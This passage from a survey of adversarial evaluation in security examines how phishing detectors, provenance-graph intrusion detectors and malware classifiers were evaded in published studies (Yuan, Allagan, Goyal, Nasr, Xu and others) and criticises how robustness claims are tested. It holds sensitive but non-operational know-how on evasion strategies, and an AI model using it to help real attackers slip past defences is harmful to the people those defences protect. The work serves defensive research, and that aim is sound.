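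In *PhishLang*, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) used a wider range of edits than SpecularNet's test did, which makes their test more informative. Their detector is a small language model that reads selected parts of a page's code, such as its forms, links and scripts. It resisted most of the 16 kinds of edit they tried, all of which leave the page's layout unchanged. For the rest, they changed how the software reads the page or retrained the model on evasive examples, then tested it again. However, success on the retest is mainly evidence that the repairs work against the attacks that prompted them. An attacker who knows about the repairs may choose a kind of edit that wasn't tested.

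### Asking people

Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people screenshots of real phishing pages that had got past a security company's detector, which compares a page's appearance with the websites of known brands. The detector's confidence had been too low to block these pages automatically, but the company's analysts later confirmed that they were phishing. The researchers asked the participants, who did not know that the study was about phishing, whether each page resembled the legitimate site.

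Some pages deceived almost everyone, including people with expertise in computing, while most participants easily recognised others as phishing. The researchers deliberately chose both good and bad imitations from the hundreds of pages the company supplied, most of which were poorly made. The results are therefore good evidence that a page can deceive both the detector and most people, but they do not estimate how often this happens.

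In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) compared evasive pages with ordinary phishing pages, which the study above did not do. They recruited 470 people in the United States and divided them into two groups of 235. Everyone judged screenshots of 15 pages, each belonging to or imitating a different well-known brand. Both groups saw 7 legitimate pages, and the other 8 were ordinary phishing pages for one group and evasive pages for the other.

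Yuan and colleagues made half of the evasive pages in the laboratory. They trained a random forest that detected 98% of ordinary phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. They then edited phishing pages in four ways and kept examples that evaded it. The other half came from real phishers and had evaded a commercial detector.

| Phishing pages shown | Share of judgments that recognised them as phishing |
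|---|---|
| Ordinary pages | 51% |
| Laboratory pages with added typing errors | 85% |
| Laboratory pages with small images in the footer, a visible password or a new background | 50% to 56%, depending on the edit |
| Real pages that evaded a commercial detector | 63% |
| All evasive pages | 62% |

The typing errors and the real pages account for nearly all of the overall difference, 62% against 51%, so that difference does not show that evading a detector in itself makes a page less convincing. For the other three edits, Yuan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference from ordinary phishing. A different selection of edits would have produced a different average, so we cannot use these studies to estimate how often evasive pages in general fail to deceive.

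The real pages may have been easier to recognise for reasons unrelated to evasion. They covered only 8 of the 15 brands, and their makers may have been careless. Yuan and colleagues had no unaltered versions of these pages for comparison.

People's explanations help show what they noticed. Of 93 explanations for pages with added typing errors, 69 mentioned the errors. Of 89 explanations for pages with a new background, only 3 mentioned the background. A new background changes far more pixels than a misspelt word, so a limit on the number of changed pixels could allow the typing errors that people notice and forbid the background change that they overlook.

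The typing errors also illustrate why partial preservation matters. In Yuan and colleagues' study, about 2% of ordinary phishing pages would get past the detector, and people misjudged 49% of the ordinary pages they saw. If misjudging a page means being deceived by it, the attacker's overall success rate is

$$0.02 \times 0.49 \approx 0.01$$

or about one in a hundred. A page with typing errors that gets past the detector deceives 15 people in a hundred. The edit makes the page much less convincing, but the attacker still comes out ahead if as few as 7% of such pages evade detection, since $0.07 \times 0.15$ is also about 0.01. An experimenter who required the altered page to be as convincing as the original would discard this attack, and might then overestimate the detector's robustness.

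This calculation is rough because someone who calls a screenshot legitimate might not enter a password on the page. Yuan and colleagues also told participants that the study was about phishing. They expected the warning to make people more alert, so the recognition rates would be an upper bound on how well people recognize phishing in ordinary life. They worry that participants who don't know the purpose, like those in the 2023 study, may give unreliable answers. Draganovic and colleagues object that warned participants are unrealistically suspicious. The 2023 approach is better suited to judging a threat because it is closer to a real encounter, but the 2024 comparison between ordinary and evasive pages is still useful because both groups received the same warning.

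Neither study let people use a working page. Yuan and colleagues sensibly wanted to avoid putting phishing pages online, but no one can tell from a screenshot whether the form still collects a password. The evidence that evasive pages deceive people therefore comes from different tests than the evidence that they function. Much of this evidence comes from overlapping teams, as Giovanni Apruzzese co-wrote both user studies and *SpacePhish*.

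### The cheapest evasion

An attacker who can choose among several working edits will usually prefer the cheapest. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) assigns a cost to each edit and calculates the least an attacker would have to spend. It uses a standard collection of 11,055 websites, 4,898 of them phishing. Thirty features describe each site, and each is scored −1 if it suggests phishing, 0 if it is neutral and +1 if it looks legitimate.

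The attacker can only raise values, which represents removing signs of phishing. The cost of turning a record $x$ into $x'$ is the sum of the costs of the individual edits:

$$C(x \to x') = \sum_{(j,\,v \to v')} c(j, v \to v')$$

Here $c(j, v \to v')$ is the price of raising feature $j$ from $v$ to $v'$. The minimal evasion cost is the price of the cheapest set of edits that makes the classifier $f$ label the site legitimate:

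$$\text{MEC}(x) = \min\{C(x \to x') : f(x') = +1\}$$

If no permitted set of edits succeeds, the cost is infinite. Allagan and colleagues based the cost of each edit on how long it takes. An edit that a phisher can make within a day counts as one unit, and one that needs several weeks counts as four.

| Feature group | Examples | −1 to 0 | 0 to +1 | −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Where links lead, security certificate | 1 | 1 | 2 |
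| Semi-domain | Length of domain registration, presence in Google's index | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure, base schedule | Age of domain, amount of traffic | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Infrastructure, strict schedule | Age of domain, amount of traffic | 4 | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The strict schedule represents an attacker who does not have time to make the infrastructure look fully legitimate. This is a reasonable assumption for most phishing. According to research that Allagan and colleagues cite, the median campaign lasts less than 21 hours and 95% end within 72 hours.

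Suppose a toy detector labels a site legitimate if either its certificate or the age of its domain has the value +1. A phishing site starts with −1 for both. Changing the certificate to +1 costs 2, and changing the domain's age to +1 costs 8. Either edit is enough, so the minimal evasion cost is 2. Under the strict schedule, the attacker cannot change the domain's age, but the minimum is still 2. If the defender stops using the certificate, the minimum rises to 8 under the base schedule and becomes infinite under the strict one.

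The study compared logistic regression, random forests and two methods that build decision trees in sequence, gradient-boosted trees and XGBoost. All were accurate on unaltered sites. Allagan and colleagues selected 300 phishing sites that all four detected, then searched for the lowest-cost evasion of each, up to a total cost of 18. The search tries combinations in order of increasing cost, so the first evasion it finds has the lowest cost the rules permit.

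| Features used | Schedule | Accuracy on unaltered sites | Median cost among sites that could evade | Sites with no evasion found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Base | 92.7% to 96.5% | 2 | 0% |
| All 30 | Strict | 92.7% to 96.5% | 2 | 0% |
| 8, mostly infrastructure | Base | 86.9% to 90.4% | 2 | 0% |
| 8, mostly infrastructure | Strict | 86.9% to 90.4% | 2 | 0% for logistic regression, 17% to 19% for the others |
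| 7, all surface | Base | 86.2% to 87.1% | 1 | 0% |

With all 30 features, the median cost was 2 for every classifier, even the more accurate ones. Nearly all the costs were small whole numbers, so the median hides small differences between classifiers. Costs ranged from 1 to 2 for the middle half of the sites with logistic regression, and from 2 to 3 with the random forest and XGBoost.

Under the base schedule, the lowest-cost evasions also relied on the same few features, with three features accounting for between 82% and 96% of all edits for each classifier. For the gradient-boosted trees, these were where the page's links lead, its certificate and where its forms send data.

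Reducing the features to 8, mostly related to infrastructure, helped only when the classifier flagged a site whose certificate already looked legitimate. The set still included the certificate, and nearly all the lowest-cost evasions began by improving it, which the attacker could not do for these sites. Under the strict schedule, this left 17% to 19% of sites with no evasion against the three tree-based classifiers. The other sites cost as little to disguise as before. Accuracy on unaltered sites was about 5 to 6 percentage points lower than with all 30 features.

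### The cost floor

Allagan and colleagues explain the similarity between classifiers with a proposition about the cheapest permitted edit, whose cost they call $c_{\min}$. If at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the detected sites can evade through one edit at that cost, then

$$\Pr(\text{MEC} \le c_{\min}) \ge \alpha$$

If $\alpha$ is at least one half, the median cost cannot exceed $c_{\min}$.

The proof takes one step. A site that can evade at cost $c_{\min}$ has a minimal evasion cost of at most $c_{\min}$, and the proposition assumes that at least a fraction $\alpha$ of sites can do this. Allagan and colleagues call the proof elementary and argue that the result is valuable because it applies to every kind of classifier.

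The proposition applies to every kind of classifier, but only where its assumption holds. A classifier that gives no weight to the surface features has no easy single-edit evasions, so the proposition places no useful limit on it. The proposition therefore cannot establish that changing the classifier is futile. The evidence for that has to come from the experiment, in which all four classifiers trained in the ordinary way had easy evasions.

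The proposition also doesn't explain the main result. The minimum cost of an edit was 1, but with all 30 features only 31% of sites could evade at that cost. The proposition then implies that at least 31% of sites have a cost of 1 or less, so the median could be 2, 8 or infinity. With the 7 surface features, 62% of sites could evade at a cost of 1, so the proposition does determine the median.

### Testing the prices

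Allagan and colleagues chose the weight of each edit themselves, so a median of 2 has no meaning outside their scale. They argue that the order of the weights matters more than their size, and they tested this by changing them. Doubling the weight of every surface edit doubled the median to 4. Halving or doubling the infrastructure weights left the median at 2, because the evasions with the lowest total weight rarely used infrastructure. Random changes of up to 20% to each weight did not change the median either.

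This is a good defence of the claim that attackers would concentrate on a few features, but one of the tests suggests that cost is not the main reason. When Allagan and colleagues multiplied the cost of surface edits by four, these edits cost as much as infrastructure edits and more than semi-domain ones. The same three features still accounted for 82% of the edits against the gradient-boosted trees. The classifier apparently relied on them so heavily that changing them was worthwhile even at the higher cost. The paper attributes robustness to "feature economics rather than model complexity", but which features the model has learned to rely on seems to matter too.

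Adding up the effort for each change is also questionable if effort is measured in time. An attacker can wait for a domain to age and for its traffic to grow at the same time, so two changes that each take a month may take only a month together. Similarly, a phisher who writes a program to make an edit can apply it to thousands of pages, so the first page may take a lot of work and the rest almost none.

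The more serious limitation is that Allagan and colleagues did not build any altered pages. The collection contains feature values but not the original websites, so they edited the records and assumed that each edit left a working phishing page. Under the grades of evidence used for network traffic, these count as edits under feature rules. The rules specify the direction and cost of each change, but they do not check whether one real site could have the resulting combination of values.

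The assumption is doubtful for one of the three most frequently edited features, which describes where a page's forms send data. A phishing page uses its forms to steal passwords. An attacker may be able to make this feature look legitimate and still receive the passwords, but that could take more work than a price of 1 or 2 covers. Other edits might still let the page steal passwords but make it less convincing, as the typing errors did.

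Allagan and colleagues describe their results as conservative because real attackers can do more than remove suspicious signs; for instance, they might add harmless-looking material. Extra options can only reduce the minimum cost, but some permitted edits may break the page or be impossible, and excluding those would raise it. The records tested therefore only partly overlap with the pages a real phisher could make, so neither the median of 2 nor the 17% to 19% is a bound.

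The collection is also old. Allagan and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks features newer detectors use, such as a page's visual similarity to a known brand. Their results are better evidence of a weakness in detectors built on the older features it does contain than about phishing detection in 2026.

### What cost adds to preservation

A test of functionality preservation treats all working evasions alike, however long they take. Suppose an attacker can evade one detector by changing a page for an hour, but can evade another only by waiting three months for a domain to age. If both pages still steal passwords, both detectors fail the test. But the second detector would stop most phishing campaigns, because they are over within three days.

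Including cost allows a designer to make a more precise robustness claim. Allagan and colleagues report the share of detected sites that an attacker with a budget of $B$ cannot disguise:

$$S(B) = \Pr(\text{MEC}(x) > B)$$

A claim of this form specifies the attacker's budget, and anyone can refute it by finding an evasion that works on a smaller one. With all 30 features, 22% to 28% of sites resisted at a budget of 2 in the configurations for which the paper gives this figure, but only 2% to 3% did at a budget of 4.

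The same approach can account for lost victims, which a cost estimate based on time leaves out. If the rates in Yuan and colleagues' study held elsewhere, a phishing page with typing errors would need about three times as many viewers as an ordinary one to deceive the same number of people. The edit's cost per victim could therefore be substantial, even though making it takes almost no time.

Finding the right edit also takes effort. The blind attackers in *SpacePhish* used low-effort edits and often achieved little, whereas Montaruli and colleagues needed only 30 queries to evade the detectors completely. Allagan and colleagues' main calculation assumes unlimited queries, but they also tried a simpler search limited to 50. With all 30 features and a budget of 2, switching to this search raised the share of sites that resisted by at most 8 percentage points. A tighter query limit might help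 a defender, provided that the attacker cannot practise on a similar detector elsewhere.

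## Testing a host detector against attacks designed for it

SpecularNet's designers tested it with page edits made to fool other phishing detectors, which is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who studies SpecularNet itself. Host detectors have a longer history of the same problem. In 2023 a research group published an attack on one generation of these detectors, and designers of later detectors then used that attack as a robustness test. In 2026 another group attacked several of the later detectors directly.

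### What a provenance-graph detector keeps

A provenance graph records how activity on a computer is connected. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its edges are recorded events, such as a process reading a file. If a browser saves a program that then runs and sends data to an outside server, the graph links these events even if they happened days apart. The Forrest detector, by contrast, only compared short runs of calls within a single program.

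Researchers hoped that detectors using provenance graphs would resist mimicry. Wagner and Soto's filler calls worked by separating the suspicious calls until every short window looked familiar. A provenance graph still links the filler to the process that produced it, and that process to the break-in. As long as the logs are intact, an attacker can add events but cannot remove the connection between the downloaded program and the stolen data.

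The full graph preserves this history, but it may contain millions of edges, and a classifier needs a list of fixed length. Designers therefore cut the graph into small pieces and summarise those. The detector Unicorn follows connections at most three steps from any node, and ProvDetector examines paths of at most ten steps. An ordinary action further than this from the break-in has the same features as a legitimate one.

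Many detectors then combine the pieces into one judgement about the whole graph, which creates another weakness. Suppose a toy detector cuts a graph into $n$ pieces, of which $u$ are unlike anything in its training data. It raises an alarm if the unfamiliar share is above a threshold $t$. If the attacker adds $m$ familiar pieces, the share becomes

$$\frac{u}{n + m}$$

If a detector raises an alarm when more than 2% of the pieces in a graph are unfamiliar, an attack with 100 unfamiliar pieces out of 1,000 triggers it at 10%. Adding 4,000 familiar pieces lowers the share to 2% and stops the alarm, even though all 100 unfamiliar pieces remain in the graph and the attack does everything it did before. Lengthening an exploit lowered the anomaly rates in Kayacık and colleagues' experiments for the same reason.

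### Five detectors and two attacks

Goyal, Han and colleagues, in *Sometimes, You Aren’t What You Do* (2023), tested whether real detectors have these weaknesses. They chose five that summarise graphs in different ways:

- StreamSpot gives every small neighbourhood in the graph equal weight and compares the total with clusters of normal graphs.
- Unicorn records how common each kind of neighbourhood is, and how this changes as the graph grows.
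- ProvDetector selects the 20 rarest paths and raises an alarm if at least three of them are unlike the paths in its training data.
- Pagoda scores each path by the share of its events that were rare or absent in training, then combines the paths into a score for the graph.
- A graph autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct normal graphs, represents each graph by the average of its nodes.

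The attacker in this study has already taken control of a process and can read the computer's logs but not alter them. The attacker can only add activity, using processes that the attack controls. Since nothing is removed, the original attack should still work. As in the Android study, functionality is preserved by construction, but this argument is stronger for events that a computer has already recorded than for rewritten programs.

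Goyal and colleagues evaded all five detectors with every one of more than 100 attack graphs. The evidence is narrower than that number suggests, because 100 of the graphs record a single attack, in which a malicious link exploits a flaw in a browser plug-in. The other attack is an intrusion through Firefox from an exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which professional testers attacked a small network. For Pagoda and the autoencoder, the paper reports results only on the plug-in attack.

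The amount of added activity varied considerably. The recordings of the browser attack average about 28,000 edges, and the normal graphs recorded with them average 295,000.

| Detector | Edges added to evade it, browser attack | Edges added to evade it, DARPA attack |
|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | 250,000 to 300,000 | 80,000 |
| Unicorn | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| ProvDetector | 9,000 | 10,000 |

ProvDetector was the easiest to evade because it bases its decision on a fixed number of paths. Goyal and colleagues predict that evading it would take about the same effort even if the graph covered months of activity.

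When the researchers used the method they had developed for Unicorn, they needed only about 40,000 edges to evade StreamSpot on the browser attack. With a less efficient method, they had to add about ten times as much activity as the attack itself contained, which made StreamSpot seem the hardest detector to evade. Any measurement of how much activity an attacker must add is therefore an upper bound on the amount needed, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on robustness.

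The researchers also checked how much the results depended on the settings of StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector, by changing one setting at a time and reusing the evasive graphs they had already made. All the graphs still evaded every version except one version of ProvDetector, which 86% of them evaded. Some of the versions were poor tests, though. One version of ProvDetector missed every unaltered attack, so it couldn't show whether altering an attack helped it evade detection.

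Mutz and colleagues had suggested combining detectors so that an attacker has to evade more than one. Goyal and colleagues tried this with the same three detectors on the DARPA attack. The other two detectors caught a variant that evaded ProvDetector, and the first attempt at a combined variant also failed. A second attempt evaded all three, so in this test combining detectors made evasion harder but didn't prevent it.

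### The live test

In most of these experiments, the researchers added activity by editing recorded graphs. They acknowledged that real activity might have side effects that an edited graph lacks, so they also ran an attack on virtual machines. The intruder broke in through Firefox, generated ordinary web traffic, then gained administrator rights and sent sensitive information to a remote server. The researchers tested StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector on the resulting logs.

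An intruder with full knowledge, who could read the training logs and knew which websites the victim had visited, evaded all three detectors. An intruder with limited knowledge knew only that Firefox was running, and visited other popular sites instead. StreamSpot and Unicorn again missed the attack completely. ProvDetector raised no alarm either, but some of the intruder's decoy visits were among the 20 paths it ranked as most unusual. Goyal and colleagues count this as a partial success for the intruder, since an analyst who looked at those paths would have found only harmless browsing.

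This is better evidence than Wagner and Soto had in 2002, because the attack and the camouflage were both run on a computer. However, it covers only one attack, against detectors trained on visits to two websites. A detector trained on a busy office computer would have a broader model of normal behaviour, which would probably help the attacker, as a larger set of accepted traces did against pH. But that model would also be harder for an intruder with limited knowledge to predict.

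### A search that found nothing

Goyal and colleagues also tried RL-S2V, a general-purpose attack on graph classifiers that uses reinforcement learning. It changes a graph, observes the classifier's response, and gradually learns which changes help. They ran it against StreamSpot in several configurations for seven days each. The attack never evaded detection, even though they gave it advantages, including a detector that was more tolerant because it had been trained on more varied activity.

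StreamSpot failed on every attack graph in the same paper. But if the only experiment had been the one with an attacker who learned from the detector's answers, StreamSpot's designers could have truthfully reported that the attacker failed after a week, and in one configuration after about three million attempts. Readers would probably have taken that as good evidence of robustness.

The difference arose because RL-S2V spent nearly all its attempts on changes that were too small to be likely to evade detection. The three million attempts each added a single edge, which was unlikely to disguise an attack of this size. Larger changes used so much memory and time that the search could make far fewer attempts. At 100,000 edges, each attempt took about 17 minutes, so a week allowed only 604. The researchers' own attack, which could generate a variant in under two seconds, first succeeded at about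 125,000 edges in this setup.

RL-S2V's designers told Goyal and colleagues that they had only tested it with one change per graph and didn't expect it to succeed at this task. A detector's designer could discover such a problem by first trying the attack on a detector already known to be weak. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the new detector isn't evidence that the new detector is robust.

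Attacks on tabular features have given similarly misleading results. One of Zaro's neural networks and the XGBoost classifier in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* each looked far more robust under a weak search than under a better one. Rules that keep the inputs realistic do not correct this and may make it worse, because an ordinary search wastes many of its attempts on inputs the rules forbid.

### How the 2023 attack became a benchmark

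Goyal and colleagues published their code so that designers could test new detectors with it. They also suggested that a detector that judges each node or edge separately might be robust to their attack, because the attack worked by diluting a judgement about a whole graph. In the toy example, each of the 100 unfamiliar pieces would still raise an alarm, however many familiar pieces surrounded them.

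Many newer detectors work this way. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents ProvFusion, which gives each node three scores, for its attributes (such as a file path), its pattern of connections, and the plausibility of its interactions. Seven simple detectors each combine one or more of these scores, and ProvFusion flags a node if at least four vote against it. The votes are not independent obstacles for an attacker, since they all derive from the same three scores.

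Yang and colleagues ran the 2023 attack against ProvFusion and report in their text that it concealed none of the malicious nodes. Their table of results is slightly less favourable:

| Edges added | Malicious nodes flagged | Harmless nodes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 23 | 31 |
| 5,000 | 22 | 34 |

The result for the unaltered graph appears to be the one for CADETS, a recording from the same DARPA exercise. ProvFusion flagged 24 malicious nodes and 1 harmless one in it, and missed 44 other malicious nodes. The attack therefore hid two of the 24 detected nodes and considerably increased false alarms. Yang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the added edges, which made nearby nodes behave inconsistently. These alarms might help an analyst if they led back to the intruder, but they also give the analyst more to check.

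A loss of two nodes is small, but Yang and colleagues added at most 5,000 edges, fewer than the 2023 attack had needed in any of the original experiments. That attack took 80,000 edges to evade StreamSpot and Unicorn on the DARPA intrusion and 10,000 to evade ProvDetector.

It is hard to take this comparison much further because the datasets differ and the size of one is unclear. Goyal and colleagues used THEIA, a different recording from the exercise, and put its size at about 4.8 million edges in their text but 46.3 million in a table. Their 80,000 edges are 1.7% of the smaller figure and 0.17% of the larger. Yang and colleagues count 4.5 million edges in CADETS, so their 5,000 are about 0.11%. Relative to the size of the graph, the 2023 attack could have added 15 times as much activity as the ProvFusion test or only one and a half times as much.

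The size of the whole graph may also be the wrong measure for ProvFusion, which evaluates nodes mainly by their surroundings. If the 5,000 edges had been spread evenly over the 68 malicious nodes in CADETS, each would have received about 74, which is a lot. The test is therefore good evidence that ProvFusion withstands modest amounts of this camouflage. It does not show what would happen at 80,000 edges, let alone what an attacker could do by studying ProvFusion's three scores.

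*ProvAgent*, by Yan, An and colleagues (2026), describes a detector that learns how entities with a particular name usually behave. If a process called nginx, the name of a common web server, starts behaving like a file-searching tool, the detector flags it. A separate group of language-model agents then investigates the alerts. Yan and colleagues ran the 2023 attack code on CADETS and report that detection remained stable. They do not state in the text how much activity they added, so the result is hard to compare with the others.

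They explain the result by arguing that harmless activity makes an attack more conspicuous if that activity is unusual for the process performing it. This is plausible for the 2023 attack, which didn't account for the names that ProvAgent relies on. An adaptive attacker would account for them, and the argument gives no reason to expect that attacker to fail.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for whole-graph detectors are not directly suitable for evaluating a detector like theirs, and they call for adaptive attacks on detectors that judge nodes and edges. They also cite an earlier benchmark in which such mimicry attacks left several newer detectors, including Flash, Magic, NodLink and Threatrace, largely unaffected.

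### An attack designed for the newer detectors

*A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies* (Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban, 2026) attacks the same four detectors with a method called Contorter. Flash and Threatrace predict from a node's surroundings whether it is a process, a file or something else, and treat a wrong prediction as suspicious. Magic measures how far a node lies from normal ones. NodLink examines only processes and flags those that a neural network trained on normal processes reconstructs badly. Contorter adds activity around each malicious node, rather than diluting the whole graph, so that the detector's representation of that node resembles a normal one.

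In the main experiments, the attacker knows which detector the victim uses, can obtain the model or train a copy, and can check whether each node is still flagged. An attacker this powerful is suitable for testing a robustness claim.

The measure is recall, the share of malicious nodes that the detector flags. Across the four detectors and seven recordings, Contorter reduced average recall by 59 percentage points, to about 21%. The results differed greatly between the recordings from the DARPA exercise and three from a later DARPA dataset, OpTC.

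| Detector | Recall after the attack, DARPA exercise | Fall in points | Recall after the attack, OpTC | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 7% | 86 | 18% | 11 |
| NodLink | 11% | 73 | 3% | 63 |
| Threatrace | 12% | 86 | 72% | 6 |
| Magic | 2% | 98 | 61% | 14 |

On the recordings from the exercise, Contorter hid nearly everything the detectors had found. On OpTC, only NodLink's detection dropped much. Nasr and colleagues suggest that OpTC contains richer information about each node and offers the attacker fewer suitable patterns to imitate.

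But the smaller losses on OpTC are not good evidence of robustness. Threatrace flagged an average of 63% of the harmless nodes there, and Magic flagged 44%. A detector that flags most nodes will flag many malicious ones whatever an attacker does, but its alarms would be unusable. Flash raised almost no false alarms on OpTC, but it found only about 29% of the malicious nodes even before the attack.

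Recall here is the share of attack nodes flagged, not the share of attacks detected. One flagged node may be enough to lead an analyst to an intrusion, so a detector with a recall of 10% might still expose the attack. At zero recall, the analyst has no flagged attack nodes to follow. Contorter reduced recall to zero in 10 of the 16 combinations of detector and exercise recording.

Nasr and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows nothing about the detector and cannot query it. Average recall fell by 41 points according to their text, or 38 according to the averages in their table. The results were erratic. Against Flash, the attack eliminated all detection on one recording but had no effect on CADETS, and an attacker who cannot check the result would not know which had happened.

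### Three verdicts on Flash

The most instructive comparison involves only Flash, which Nasr and colleagues attacked on eight datasets using Contorter and two versions of the older approach. One version followed the robustness test in Flash's own published code, which attaches extra edges to malicious nodes but doesn't update the node descriptions, so the altered graph is inconsistent. The other version updates the descriptions to match the new edges.

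| Attack on Flash | Average recall | Average number of edges added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0 |
| Flash's published robustness test | 85% | 780,576 |
| The same approach with consistent descriptions | 43% | 3,409,971 |
| Contorter, without knowledge of the detector | 33% | 86,430 |
| Contorter, with full knowledge | 8% | 134,247 |

Flash detected almost nothing under Contorter with full knowledge. The published test alone would not have revealed this weakness, because the edges it added made malicious nodes look stranger and therefore easier to detect. On one OpTC recording, the added edges raised recall from 19% to 100%.

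The middle of the table also shows that realistic constraints can strengthen an attack. Making the altered records consistent removed graphs that no computer could have produced, and average recall fell from 85% to 43%. The impossible graphs had been easier to detect because their contradictions were a sign of something abnormal. In Zaro's experiments, by contrast, correcting the arithmetic of altered flows made almost no difference.

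Nasr and colleagues state that Contorter needs about seven times fewer additions than earlier attacks. Their table, which covers only Flash, gives a ratio of about 6 for the published test and 25 for the consistent version. The ratio of 25 comes largely from one recording, on which the older approach added more than 24 million edges and still failed. Without that recording, the ratio is about 3. The researchers also kept adding edges with the older approach until recall stopped falling, so where it failed, the count reflects when they stopped rather than how many edges evasion requires. On one OpTC recording, the older approach added slightly fewer edges than Contorter and hid more nodes.

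Contorter's totals are not directly comparable with those in the ProvFusion test either. On CADETS, Contorter added about 94,000 edges to evade Flash, nearly 19 times the largest number that Yang and colleagues tried. But Nasr and colleagues label 12,852 CADETS nodes as malicious, while Yang and colleagues label 68, so Contorter added only about seven edges per malicious node. Because the labels differ so much, recall on CADETS also measures different things in the two papers.

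### Whether the altered attacks ran

All of these recall figures come from edited graphs. For one of the OpTC attacks, Nasr and colleagues also carried out some of the added activity on a real Windows computer. A script attempted the individual events, such as reading a file or loading a library, and 80.6% succeeded. The researchers discarded about 10% because the files involved were missing from the test computer's logs, and another 10% because the network addresses no longer responded.

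This shows that most of the events can happen on a computer, but not that the evasive attack works, because the paper reports no detection result for the events that the script performed. The fifth that the script didn't perform may matter, since a malicious node might still stand out without those events. The process that the intruder controls may also lack the permissions to perform some events that the script could.

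The committee that accepted the paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy raised the same concern. It noted that the paper had no way to verify that the added events were possible under real system constraints, and that the reported performance might therefore be inaccurate. Nasr and colleagues reply that their method discards events never seen in earlier logs, and that an attacker could inspect the rest by hand. Both steps make impossible events less likely but don't replace running the attack. The live test in 2023 was much smaller but is stronger evidence on this point, because the detectors processed logs of an attack that had taken place.

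Contorter's results are therefore strong evidence that the four detectors' representations can be manipulated, but weaker evidence about how often a real intruder could do so. They still undermine any robustness claim for those detectors that rests on the 2023 attack. The 2025 benchmark that Yang and colleagues cite found all four largely unaffected by that kind of mimicry, but a year later an attack aimed at them removed most of their recall on the exercise recordings.

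The results may not extend to other designs. Nasr and colleagues list five other detectors that they did not attack: Kairos, R-Caid, Captain, Prographer and Orthrus. Three of these had public code. Some judge edges as well as nodes, and the researchers expect that Contorter could be adapted to them. For Kairos, they think it would have to be combined with another attack because Kairos also considers how rare a node is. R-Caid is particularly interesting because three of the researchers behind the 2023 attack designed it, and because it links each node to the root cause of its activity, the kind of history that the earlier summaries lost.

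They did not test ProvFusion or ProvAgent either. Both resisted an attack built for detectors that work differently, as Flash had. An adaptive test of ProvFusion would have to target its three scores together, and one of ProvAgent would have to target the match between names and behaviour. Until someone runs such tests and confirms on a live computer that the altered attacks still work, the evidence that these two detectors are robust is about as strong as the evidence for Flash was before Contorter.

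## Testing whether hardening holds against working malware

An altered malicious file is easier to check than the edited graphs that Nasr and colleagues used, because an experimenter can run the file and watch what it does. A designer who hardens a detector by training it on altered files, then tests it on more of them, needs to know whether the files in each set still do harm.

### Running altered files in a sandbox

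A sandbox is an isolated computer, usually a virtual machine, where researchers can run malware without infecting other machines. Software records what the malware does, including which programs it starts and which internet addresses it contacts. To check whether an altered file preserves the original's functionality, researchers run both and compare the records.

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, made this comparison part of an automated attack on two detectors of malicious PDF files, PDFrate and Hidost. The PDFs exploited flaws in an old version of Adobe's reader to download more malware. The attack repeatedly altered each file at random and discarded versions that no longer contacted the expected addresses. Against each detector, it found a version of all 500 files that still contacted those addresses but was classified as harmless. This took one desktop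 computer less than six days for PDFrate and about two for Hidost.

The Hidost result is more surprising because its designers had tested it on 5,000 malicious files against the strongest mimicry attack they could conceive, and the number of missed files rose only from 28 to 30. They had assumed that attackers could only add content, since deleting any might break the exploit. The sandbox showed that many deletions did not break it. But 761 of the 2,859 evasive versions only added features, so the designers' search had also missed evasions that their assumption allowed.

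Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) later corrected the 100% success rate. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, they found that the attack software had computed the wrong features for this detector. With the error fixed, the attack failed on 16 of 100 test files. The sandbox could not have revealed the error, because it checks whether a file still works, not whether the detector misses it.

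### What a sandbox can miss

Xu and colleagues compared only the web addresses that a file requested and the names of the servers it looked up. Their sandbox had no internet connection, so a simulated server answered the requests with dummy files. The check could therefore show that the exploit ran and tried to fetch more malware, but not that the rest of the attack would succeed.

Malware also does not always behave the same way each time it runs. Xu and colleagues ran each of the 500 original files ten times and used each file's most frequent behavior record as its reference. On average, 95% of runs matched the reference, but for the least consistent file only half did. A test based on a single run would therefore reject about one unaltered file in twenty. Such errors make an attack look weaker than it is, because the experimenter discards versions that work.

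A larger problem is that many malicious files do nothing visible in a sandbox. Another analysis tool had found network calls in 9,688 of the PDFs, but only 1,414 produced network activity when Xu and colleagues ran them. They attribute the difference to the imperfect simulated network and to malware that may recognise a sandbox. *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (2020) excluded more than 90% of its original samples as non-functional.

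Xu and colleagues argue that these exclusions don't matter much, since real attackers can build a check that suits their own malware. That argument works well for showing that a detector is vulnerable, but less well for showing that it is robust, because the result then covers only malware that runs readily in a sandbox.

Checks that never run the file are less reliable. Xu and colleagues tried a tool that looks for malicious code without confirming that the code runs in a real PDF reader, and the tool accepted many broken files. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) relies only on checks that don't run the file. It reports that 87% to 96% of altered Windows programs passed each of four checks, including checks of the file's structure and its table of imported functions, but a program can pass all four and still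 crash.

The same paper reports that functionality-preserving attacks succeeded 24.9% of the time against its defence, but the calculation appears to adjust for broken files twice. The attack evaded the detector in 29.3% of cases, and the average pass rate was 92.4%. Multiplying the two gives 27.0%, which the paper also reports, and multiplying by the pass rate again gives 24.9%.

### How often altered programs break

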